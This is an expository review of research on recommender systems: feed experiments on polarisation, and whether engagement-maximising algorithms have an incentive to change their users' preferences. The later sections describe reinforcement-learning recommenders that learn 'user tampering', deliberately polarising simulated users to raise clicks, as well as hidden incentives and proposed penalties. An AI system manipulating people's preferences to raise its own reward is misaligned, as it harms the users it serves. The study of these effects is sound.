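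Tastes in this simulation never change, so people converge in what they consume, not in what they like. The strong effect of the top position probably matters too, although Chaney and colleagues report the same results under other assumptions about position.

Barlacchi and colleagues started from the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers in 1,561 product categories. After six months of real purchases, they simulated two years, retraining each recommender monthly. They varied the probability that a purchase came from a list of 20 recommendations. When it did not, the shopper chose from a set made up of 40 per cent bestsellers, 40 per cent things she had bought before and 20 per cent random unfamiliar items.

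As shoppers relied more on recommendations, each person spread her purchases more evenly over the categories she bought from, but total sales became more concentrated under most of the systems. The two most different systems were LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between shoppers and products, and NeuMF, a neural network that predicted purchases best. When shoppers followed every recommendation, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and the average overlap between two shoppers' purchases rose by 110 per cent. Under NeuMF, the overlap fell by as much as 33 per cent, and sales ended up about as concentrated as without recommendations.

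Homogenisation therefore depends on the algorithm, and in this simulation the most accurate system did not produce it. But the simulated shoppers are crude. When they ignore the recommender, their choices depend on how popular a category is, what they bought before, and chance. The model leaves out prices and how much shoppers would enjoy a product, so it can show sales becoming concentrated but not whether shoppers are worse off.

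### The filter bubble claim

For political opinion, the most common worry has been that recommenders would drive people apart. Eli Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble* (2011) popularized the argument that people click on what they agree with, a recommender responds by showing them more of it, and they see less of what might change their minds. Many later writers added that people would then become more extreme or more hostile to the other side. In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the stronger claim that YouTube leads people to ever more extreme videos, a pattern researchers call a rabbit hole.

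Polarisation can be ideological, meaning that people's opinions on an issue move towards the extremes, or affective, meaning that people are hostile towards the opposing party. Researchers often measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The claim is partly right about what people see. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) analysed data on all active adult Facebook users in the United States in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4 per cent of what she saw from friends, pages and groups that shared her political leaning, and 14.7 per cent from the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters from their own side. But people choose their friends and the pages they follow, so the algorithm is responsible for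 only part of this. Political content made up only about 7 per cent of what the median user saw.

### Experiments on real feeds

Showing that a feed changes opinions requires an experiment. Nyhan and colleagues, a team of academics and Meta employees, reduced like-minded content for some of 23,377 Facebook users for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. Such content made up 36.2 per cent of what these users saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. More of the replacement content came from neutral sources than from opposing ones. The reduction had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 55th percentile.

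*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from the same project that gave some users a feed with the newest posts first. It also lasted three months, with over 20,000 participants on Facebook and over 20,000 on Instagram. Users with the new feed spent much less time on the platforms but showed no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge. According to a 2023 summary by IDDP, an institute at George Washington University, they saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms but less uncivil content on Facebook, and the effects of these changes could have offset each other. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the control group did not have Facebook's usual algorithm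 throughout.

The YouTube experiments came closer to testing the filter bubble directly. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues recruited 8,883 people for four studies on a website that imitated YouTube. In three of the studies, people watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For some people, two of the four agreed with the video they had just watched and two disagreed. For others, three agreed and one disagreed.

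The three-to-one recommendations changed what people watched but had almost no effect on their opinions. The studies could detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. The researchers found only two shifts, both in the same study, of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates whose first video was conservative. In the fourth study, people watched a fixed sequence of videos, and those whose videos became steadily more extreme changed their opinions no more than the others did.

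Liu and colleagues argue that an average session of 23 minutes is long for an experiment on persuasion. But the two groups watched much the same videos in that time. The three-to-one recommendations raised the share of chosen videos from a viewer's own side by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives, which is about a quarter to a half of one extra video over four choices. The experiments are good evidence against rapid radicalisation by a slightly more slanted feed, but, as the researchers acknowledge, they provide little evidence about what years of such a feed would do.

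Another experiment changed how hostile people's feeds were. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 campaign. A longer 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gives the details. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and flagged those with at least four. For seven days, the extension pushed flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added about eleven a day to others'.

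People who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Both estimates are imprecise (the first could plausibly be from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees), but the two treatments had opposite effects and surveys inside the feed showed the same pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The final survey took place the day after the treatment ended, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

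### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Most of these experiments changed the feeds of people who had already been using an algorithmic feed, often for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also covers people who had been avoiding one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent had used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one.

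Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2 per cent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed. Their party identification and affective polarisation did not change. Among people who had used the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no detectable effect on any of these measures. This second group was about three times as large as the first, so a small sample can't explain the difference.

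Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. The algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and political activists and fewer from news organisations. Some people who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had not. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts it had led them to follow.

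This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. The researchers could see which accounts people followed for only 556 of those who began on the chronological feed. The share following any conservative account was 3.7 percentage points higher among those who switched, a difference of about ten people. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

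The result is evidence that a feed can change opinions, but it doesn't fit the filter bubble story, in which Democrats would see less conservative content. On X, the algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent, and the share that Republicans and independents saw from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent. Yet the change in opinions seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. If that pattern is real, the algorithm would widen the gap between the parties on these issues even though hostility between them did not grow.

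### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Length of treatment | What changed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues, Facebook | 3 months | About a third less content from like-minded sources | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | Newest posts first | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues, imitation of YouTube | About 23 minutes | One more agreeing video among four recommendations | Almost none |
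| Piccardi and colleagues, X | 7 days | Fewer or more hostile political posts | About 2 degrees out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | 7 weeks | Algorithm switched on or off | 0.12 standard deviations when switched on, none detected when switched off |

The studies may disagree less than they seem to. People's ratings of the opposing party typically have a standard deviation of around 20 degrees, so the 2-degree change on X is about 0.1 standard deviations. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed an effect the size of the one on X.

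The treatments also differed in how much political content they affected. Reducing content from like-minded sources mostly removed nonpolitical posts, such as holiday photographs. The reranking experiment on X targeted hostile political posts, in feeds where about a third of posts were political. It also included only people whose feeds contained some politics, so its result may not apply to people who use X for other topics, such as football.

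Duration alone does not explain why the results differ, since one experiment found an effect after seven days and another found none after three months. Changes in people's networks may matter more. The Facebook and Instagram experiments left people with the friends and pages they already had, while the experiment on X that switched the algorithm on gave people weeks to find new accounts. The experiments also measured different outcomes, and opinions about a current investigation probably change more easily than long-standing party loyalty.

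### What experiments on individuals can miss

All these experiments compare people who live in the same society. If Facebook has made American politics angrier over fifteen years, it has affected both the treatment and control groups, so changing one group's feed for three months won't reveal it. People in the treatment group also talk to relatives and colleagues whose feeds are unchanged.

The music experiment needed eight separate worlds for this reason. If Salganik and colleagues had shown the same download counts to everyone except a few randomly chosen people, they could have measured how the counts affected an individual's choices, but they would not have discovered that a different song could have become the most popular. Even with over 14,000 participants, they had only eight worlds to compare each time they ran the experiment, and researchers can't create separate copies of a whole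 country.

Creators also respond to the ranking. After Facebook gave more weight to comments and reshares in 2018, political parties in Europe complained to the company that the change had pushed them towards attacking their opponents. According to leaked documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, one Polish party's team estimated that negative posts had risen from half of its output to 80 per cent. The party had a reason to blame the platform, which may have affected its estimate.

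Ordinary users seem to adapt as well. In a 2021 study of 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people, William Brady and colleagues found that those who received more likes and retweets than usual for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it later. The likes came from other people, but a ranking system influences how many people see a post and can like it. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes later work in which Brady's team found that engagement-based ranking amplifies moralised and toxic political content. People who see mostly this kind of content may overestimate how angry others are, and some may then copy the tone.

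Chaney and colleagues mention that Amazon and Netflix use records of what customers watch to decide which films and shows to make. Recommendations can therefore affect which films and shows exist as well as which ones people find.

The experiments on feeds left out nearly all of this. Liu and colleagues say they held the supply of videos largely fixed. In the experiment on X, no politician would notice that 1,256 people were seeing fewer hostile posts. If X ranked such posts lower for everybody, the people who write them would lose most of their audience. Some might write more calmly, which would make the effect on society larger than the experiment suggests. Others might learn to phrase the same hostility in ways the language model doesn't flag, which would make the effect smaller.

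## Does a system that maximises engagement have an incentive to change its users?

A recommender can raise engagement by finding posts that better suit its users' preferences, or by shifting those preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. A score that counts only engagement rewards both. A system that maximises engagement over a long period can therefore have an incentive to change its users, even if nobody at the company intends it. "Incentive" here means only that the change would raise the system's score.

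In simulations, algorithms learn to change users' preferences in ways that increase engagement. The evidence from real feeds is much more limited. It shows that companies optimise for how users will behave weeks later, but not that their systems do so by changing what people want.

### How the argument works

The argument for such an incentive assumes that recommendations can change preferences, that some preferences produce more engagement than others, and that the system is rewarded for later engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some preferences might produce more engagement. A platform may have more content for one taste than for another, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

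We can add invented numbers to the example of the woman who reads about politics and home renovation. She clicks on 30 per cent of political posts and 20 per cent of renovation posts. Once she has seen 20 renovation posts, she becomes keen on the subject and clicks on half of the renovation posts she sees after that.

| Posts shown | Expected clicks, politics only | Expected clicks, renovation only |
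|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 4 |
| 30 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 30 | 44 |

A myopic recommender, which optimises only the user's next response, shows her posts about politics. A long-horizon recommender, which optimises total engagement over many future interactions, gets more clicks by showing her renovation posts if its horizon is longer than 30 posts. It loses two clicks over the first 20 posts but gains more than two later. This gain depends entirely on her becoming more likely to click on renovation posts. If she kept clicking on only 20 per cent of them, politics posts would get more clicks over any horizon.

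An interest in renovation is harmless enough, but the sums would be the same if the second subject were conspiracy theories.

### Learning by trial and error

A recommender can learn such a strategy without engineers designing it. Long-horizon recommenders typically use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most total reward. The master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) explains the idea with Pac-Man. Eating a power pellet earns few points at the time, but it lets the player eat ghosts, which are worth many. A program that plays thousands of games will learn to go after power pellets because they tend to precede high scores.

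In a feed, the action is a recommendation and the reward is a click or a minute of viewing. The state describes the current situation, usually as a record of recent recommendations and the user's reactions. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state. After every step, it adjusts the estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the highest estimate for any action in the new state. Over many updates, a late click raises the estimates for the earlier recommendations that made it more likely.

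Designers usually multiply rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.9, a click ten steps away counts 35% as much as a click now, and with 0.99 it counts 90% as much. With a factor of 0, the system is myopic, meaning that it considers only the immediate reward.

The system cannot observe the user's preferences, so they are not part of the state, but it can still learn to change them. If renovation posts tend to precede more clicks, the system raises its estimate of their value, whether the posts revealed an interest or created one.

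### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether Q-learning would learn to change users in order to increase engagement. Their simulated recommender shows a user 30 articles one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a set probability of clicking on articles from each source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with 40 per cent for left-wing articles and 10 per cent for the others. In the simulation, recommendations can change users in one way. When a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click on her own side's articles afterwards, up to a maximum of 75 per cent.

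The system was trained on five users, ranging from strong left to strong right. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist articles, which helped to identify the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the session it mostly showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom the system could not polarise, got articles that suited them. The same three phases appeared with partisan users who were not included in the training.

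Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. Their definition compares a system with one produced by the same learning process in a world where recommendations don't affect preferences. The original system exploits user tampering if the two would make different recommendations in at least one situation.

This definition helps answer the objection that the argument would condemn every recommender, since all recommendations influence people somehow. A system that changes its users as a side effect still passes the test if it would have made the same recommendations anyway. But a system can fail the test without being harmful. For example, a music app fails if it starts newcomers on accessible jazz because they will then listen to more jazz later. The test identifies influence that a system uses to increase engagement, but somebody still has to judge whether that influence is good for the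 user.

The simulation does not show how much reward a system would lose by avoiding tampering altogether. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their system with a crude alternative, which picked sources at random for the first ten articles, a third of the session, and then stuck to whichever source had done best. The alternative received similar rewards. They conclude that their system settled on tampering even though safer strategies were about as good. However, about three of the ten random articles would come from the side opposed to a partisan user, so the crude system polarised people as well.

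The result also depends on the polarising effect the researchers assumed. They based it on a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The large Facebook experiment of 2020 found no change in polarisation when people saw less content from their own side, though most of what replaced it was neutral rather than opposing. If the real effect is weak, thirty articles will not be enough to make tampering worthwhile.

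### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that companies estimate, before deploying a recommender, how it would change its users, and train it to avoid changes that look suspect.

Carroll and colleagues describe a user's preferences at time *t* as a hidden list of numbers *u*, and an item as a list *x*. The user's engagement with the item is the product *u*·*x*, the same quantity used as affinity in Dean and Morgenstern's model. Carroll and colleagues learn the rule for how preferences change, rather than assuming one, by training a neural network on records of which items users saw and which they chose.

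The network uses a user's history to estimate her current preferences. Nobody can check the estimate directly, so the researchers test it against her behaviour. They assume a formula that turns preferences into choices, in which items with a higher *u*·*x* are more likely to be chosen, and train the network until its estimates predict what users chose next. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it offer items to a simulated user, use the network to predict her choice, add that choice to her history, and repeat.

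A forecast of change is not yet a verdict on it. Carroll and colleagues therefore define "safe shifts", meaning paths of preference change that a designer is willing to trust. They suggest two. One is no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other is the path her preferences would take if she got random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. They then measure how far a recommender takes her from a safe path:

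D = Σ E[*x*·*u* − *x*·*u*(safe)]

Here *x* is the item she chose at each step, *u* is her preferences under the recommender, *u*(safe) is what her preferences would have been on the safe path, and E is the expected value. The formula measures how much of her engagement exists only because she has changed. Suppose a feed has moved the woman's affinity for renovation from 0.50 to 0.89. A pure renovation video now gives an engagement of 0.89, compared with 0.50 under her initial preferences, so it adds 0.39 to the distance.

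Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. The users start near 130 degrees and tend to adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. The researchers made their choices less random around two other points on the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving users there.

They trained a myopic and a long-horizon recommender to maximise engagement alone. They trained two more with a penalty for moving users away from the safe paths. The table shows how much engagement each system produced, judged by the users' actual preferences and by the two safe alternatives:

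| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system without a penalty produced the most engagement, but the items it recommended would have been worthless to the users at the start. On the sum of the three measures, it did 35 per cent worse than the myopic system, which did 40 per cent worse than the long-horizon system with the penalty.

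The second gap is unsurprising, because the penalised system was trained to maximise that sum. The comparison between the two unpenalised systems is more informative, since neither was trained to score well on the safe measures. The penalty also reduces engagement by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A company that already used a myopic system would lose only about 8 per cent by switching to the penalised one.

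These figures come from training and evaluation with full knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences worked. A real company would have to rely on the learned model. When the researchers did the same, the penalised system still scored 15.52, against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two correctly, so a company could have used it to identify the worse system, but its estimate of the gap would have been unreliable because it put the unpenalised system's score at 7.17, more than twice the true value.

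Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users. Their experiment is good evidence that this incentive can matter and that a penalty can counter it, but it does not show how often real users and catalogues have the features that make such changes worthwhile for the system.

### Which changes are acceptable?

Any penalty for changing users needs a baseline to measure the change from. A user's initial preferences are a poor baseline over long periods, because people often change for good reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics on her own. A system that still judged its recommendations by her old preferences would keep showing her very little political content.

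A random feed allows for some change, but it still differs from having no recommender. It shows people what creators have uploaded, and creators produce what the ranking promotes. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, even random recommendations eventually pushed interests to extremes. Carroll and colleagues would have preferred to know how a person's preferences would develop if she could see and consider everything on offer. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they used random recommendations instead.

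In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that neither baseline accounts for what the user thinks of the change. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, much like a second-order desire. Someone may enjoy a film and wish that she didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recipe app that gradually gave this author a taste for mushrooms would shift the author's preferences away from the initial ones, and probably from those that random recipes would have produced, yet the author would be pleased.

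People also care how their preferences change. Someone might be happy to grow fond of opera by taking a course, but resent an app that caused the same change without asking. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent in advance, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. It could also show users what it has inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them reject the inference.

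Clicks do not reveal meta-preferences, so a system would have to rely on surveys, with all their problems. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender might get around the restriction by changing the meta-preferences themselves.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why a user's approval may not justify a system's influence on that user. In their example, Bob does not now want to be shown conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them. If he became a believer, he would always want to see them. The first conspiracy post scores −100 because he hates it, but it converts him, and each later one scores 100. If a system adds up his reactions as they occur, the total is positive from the third post onwards.

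The system should never show Bob such posts if it is judged by his initial preferences, but it should convert him if it is judged by his final ones. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can describe influence that seems welcome, such as a fitness app that keeps urging a tired man to exercise until he has more energy and is glad of it. The mathematics can't distinguish these cases, so designers have to make a moral judgement about the kind of change.

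Adding up reactions can even favour something that a person would reject both before and after the change. A further example from the same paper works as follows, with a "quiet" and a "pushy" feed added here to make it concrete:

| | Value of the quiet feed | Value of the pushy feed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 5 | 0 |
| After the change | 25 | 20 |

The pushy feed changes the person and keeps her changed, while the quiet feed lets her revert. She prefers the quiet feed whether or not she has changed. But the pushy feed earns the system 20 points a round after the first, compared with 5 for the quiet feed, so a system that maximises engagement shows her the pushy one. Someone with a strong habit of checking an app could be in this position if she uses everything on it more than she used to but would have preferred fewer notifications all along.

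The 2024 paper compares eight possible objectives and finds a flaw in each. Some reward influence that the user might reject, and others forbid nearly every action. One of the most cautious allows a system to act only if every version of the person would rate the results at least as highly as having no system. In Bob's case, no action meets that condition.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take a different approach and limit how much a system may change people. They compare a person's expected preferences under the recommender with her expected preferences under a reference system. If gap(*t*) is the distance between the two at time *t*, a recommender is acceptable only if

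Σ gap(*t*) ≤ B and gap(*t*) ≤ δ at every step

where B is a total budget for influence and δ is a cap. Suppose that three renovation videos raise the woman's affinity for renovation from 0.50 to 0.65, 0.79 and 0.89, while under the reference system it would have stayed at 0.50. The gaps are 0.15, 0.29 and 0.39, and they add up to 0.83. A budget of 0.5 would rule out the third video, and so would a cap of 0.3.

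No experiments have tested the proposal yet, and the formula has some odd consequences. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so it would allow a sudden jump of 0.29. The same change also counts against the budget repeatedly. If the woman develops a lasting interest in jazz that creates a gap of 0.1, she uses up a budget of 0.5 in five steps, even if nothing else about her changes. Because the formula compares averages, it might show no gap for a system that was equally likely to push a person to the left or the right.

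Limiting influence also still requires a baseline. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the context. For an educational system it might be a human tutor, and for someone with an addiction, leaving existing preferences alone could be the wrong standard. They also require that the person endorse the outcome in retrospect. But the converted Bob would endorse his conversion, so only the limits on influence, or the proposal's separate rule against worsening factual errors, could protect him.

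### Are myopic systems safe?

Many deployed recommenders mainly predict a user's immediate reactions to each post. A system that optimised only for these reactions would have no incentive to change its users, so the incentive argument may seem to apply to few real feeds.

Myopic systems can still have bad effects on people. A headline that promises more than the article delivers may get a click but make the reader trust the feed less afterwards. A myopic system ignores the loss of trust and shows the headline, while a long-horizon system might learn to avoid it. According to the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Lengthening the horizon may reduce clickbait but give the system an incentive to build habits in its users that take weeks to form.

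A system can also behave as if it were planning ahead even when each of its predictions is myopic. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would raise a system's performance but training does not teach the system that behaviour. They found that changing the training procedure can cause the system to learn it, even if the measure of success stays the same.

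In one test, a program repeatedly chooses whether to invest. Investing takes away half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. A program that maximises only its current-round score should never invest, and programs with ordinary myopic training almost never did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many of the programs now learned to invest. Each program still learned from immediate rewards, but those that happened to invest scored higher when the researchers compared them, so they were more likely to be copied.

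A/B testing could have a similar effect. If one version of a feed happens to make people more habitual users, it will score better in a test of retention after a month, and the company will adopt it, even though every version predicts only the next click. The pressure is probably weaker than in the simulation, because a company may compare only a few versions at a time over several weeks. Krueger and colleagues found that selection revealed the incentive more often when they compared more programs and replaced them more frequently.

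The researchers also built a simple simulated news recommender in which users become more interested in whatever topic it places at the top, and return more often if they like what they see there. With the same selection procedure, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly, which suggests that a weak predictor may be unable to exploit the incentive.

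As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program to a different copy of its environment after every step, so that another program would benefit from its investments. A company could do something similar by randomly reassigning users to versions every day. The remedy worked in most of the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

Retraining can also lead a system to optimise over a longer period. In 2016 YouTube ranked videos by how long it expected the user's whole session to last. For each candidate video, such a system predicts how much the person will watch in total if it shows that video next. The prediction depends on what the current system tends to show afterwards. Once the company deploys the new ranking, people's sessions get longer, and the next version learns from those sessions and improves on the last. The 2024 paper argues that, in a simple setting, this process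 should eventually arrive at the same strategy as reinforcement learning if nothing interrupts it, even though each version only chooses the next video. Real platforms change their content, users and metrics all the time, so they may never get close.

The metric determines how far ahead such a system effectively optimises. A system that maximises session length isn't rewarded for a taste that takes months to develop, but one that maximises retention over several weeks might be. Some immediate actions are also proxies for future engagement. X's August 2026 weights count a predicted follow eight times as much as a predicted like, and a follow affects what a person sees long after that visit. X could therefore favour posts that change people's future feeds while predicting only their next action.

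### Evidence from working systems

Some companies have tested recommenders explicitly optimised for users' later behaviour. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports a small live experiment with a system that took into account how much people would listen over the next 60 days. Most of its recommendations differed from those of a system designed to get people to start listening. Fewer people tried what it recommended, but median listening over 60 days was more than 80 per cent higher.

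The experiment confirms that a longer horizon can greatly change what people see. The simplest explanation is that the system picked shows people were likely to stick with. People may stick with a show because it suits them or because it forms a habit, and 60-day listening rises in both cases, so the higher figure doesn't show that anyone's taste changed.

Pinterest ran a much larger test from April to June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that Pinterest changed its ranking to favour posts that people were likely to return to. Clicks on revisited posts rose by about 1 per cent and the number of active users by about 0.1 per cent. These gains could reflect a more useful service, since someone planning a kitchen has good reason to return to a saved picture. The test shows that a large platform optimises for behaviour up to a week ahead,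 but it measured only behaviour, not users' preferences.

Even a lasting rise in engagement after an algorithm changes is weak evidence that the algorithm has altered anyone's preferences, because the system may have corrected a mistake about what its users liked. Luo and colleagues give this explanation for the rise in engagement after the bedtime reminders in China.

Outside researchers cannot usually run such experiments, so they often use automated accounts to record what a feed recommends. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) uses a language model to imitate users who keep watching videos on a disputed topic, such as vaccination, and tracks whether the recommendations drift towards one side. The paper also cites earlier work in which TikTok recommended right-leaning content even to accounts that had started with left-leaning videos. These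 audits can show that a feed pushes in a certain direction, but not that it changes people, because the automated accounts have no preferences to change.

A company could test the incentive argument more directly by giving one random group a recommender that maximises long-term engagement and another group one that maximises only immediate engagement. After several months, it could erase what both systems had learned, offer both groups the same selection, and see whether they still chose differently. To find out whether the long-term system gained by changing people, the company would also have to check whether the tastes that system had encouraged produced the most engagement.

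## Why can a feed hold people's attention without serving them?

A feed can serve a person badly without changing her preferences. Whether it does depends on how closely her engagement tracks her welfare (how well her life goes).

There is a serious case for treating engagement as a guide to welfare. Nobody has to open Instagram, and someone who spends an hour there gives up other things she could have done, which is some evidence that she values it. If the feed gets worse, she can switch to a rival app or a book, and the company loses advertising revenue. On this view, a company that maximises engagement is competing to be useful without having to decide what is good for people.

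Some evidence supports this. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 specialists, including staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept a random group of users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years. Those users spent much less time on the platform and came back less often. On Twitter they saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings gave people substantially more consumer surplus (the difference between what they would pay for something and what they do pay) than a bestseller list did, although some gained much more than others.

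But economists usually estimate consumer surplus from people's choices, so a figure like this already assumes that people choose what is good for them. The defence of engagement also assumes that people who are badly served will leave, and both assumptions can be wrong.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with the example of a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has nearly emptied the bowl may love chips and want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who judges only by how much the guest has eaten will refill the bowl in either case.

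Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves who share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead, and they measure the user's welfare by its judgement. An item appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. They call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

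The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and it still wants more after each item with probability *q*. With each item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of what they could be doing elsewhere.

A visit therefore has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* per item, for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. After that the items are worth nothing to her, but she can leave only when one fails to grip the impulsive self. On average she sees another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, and each costs her *W*. Adding the phases gives

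Engagement = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W*·*p*/(1 − *p*)

If *q* rises, the content interests her for longer, and engagement and welfare both go up, as long as *v* is greater than *W*. If *p* rises, engagement goes up but welfare goes down. A company that sees only the length of her visits can't tell whether *q* or *p* has risen.

In a hypothetical example, Feed A shows a user 10 items that are each worth +1 to her after accounting for the time they take, followed by 20 that keep her scrolling but are worth −0.8 each. Feed B shows her 12 items worth +1 each, after which she stops scrolling.

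| | Items she is glad to see | Items that only pull her on | Engagement | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 10 at +1 | 20 at −0.8 | 30 | −6 |
| Feed B | 12 at +1 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

A company that compared the feeds in an A/B test by counting items would choose Feed A, 30 to 12. It could make this mistake without being greedy. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy and takes long visits as a sign that they are.

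### How much protection does leaving give?

In the model, the reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it knows how visits turn out on average. The user would never open Feed A, because she would expect to lose 6 on each visit. This supports the claim that badly served people leave, but the choice to stay away protects them less than it seems to.

Feed A fits the formulas if *v* is 1.8, *W* is 0.8, *q* is 0.9 and *p* is about 0.952. Suppose the company starts with content that never grips the impulsive self and gradually makes it more moreish, with everything else unchanged:

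| *p* | Unwanted items | Engagement if she opens the app | Welfare if she opens the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 9.2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 6.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | 2.8 |
| 0.926 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| 0.952 | 20 | 30 | −6 |

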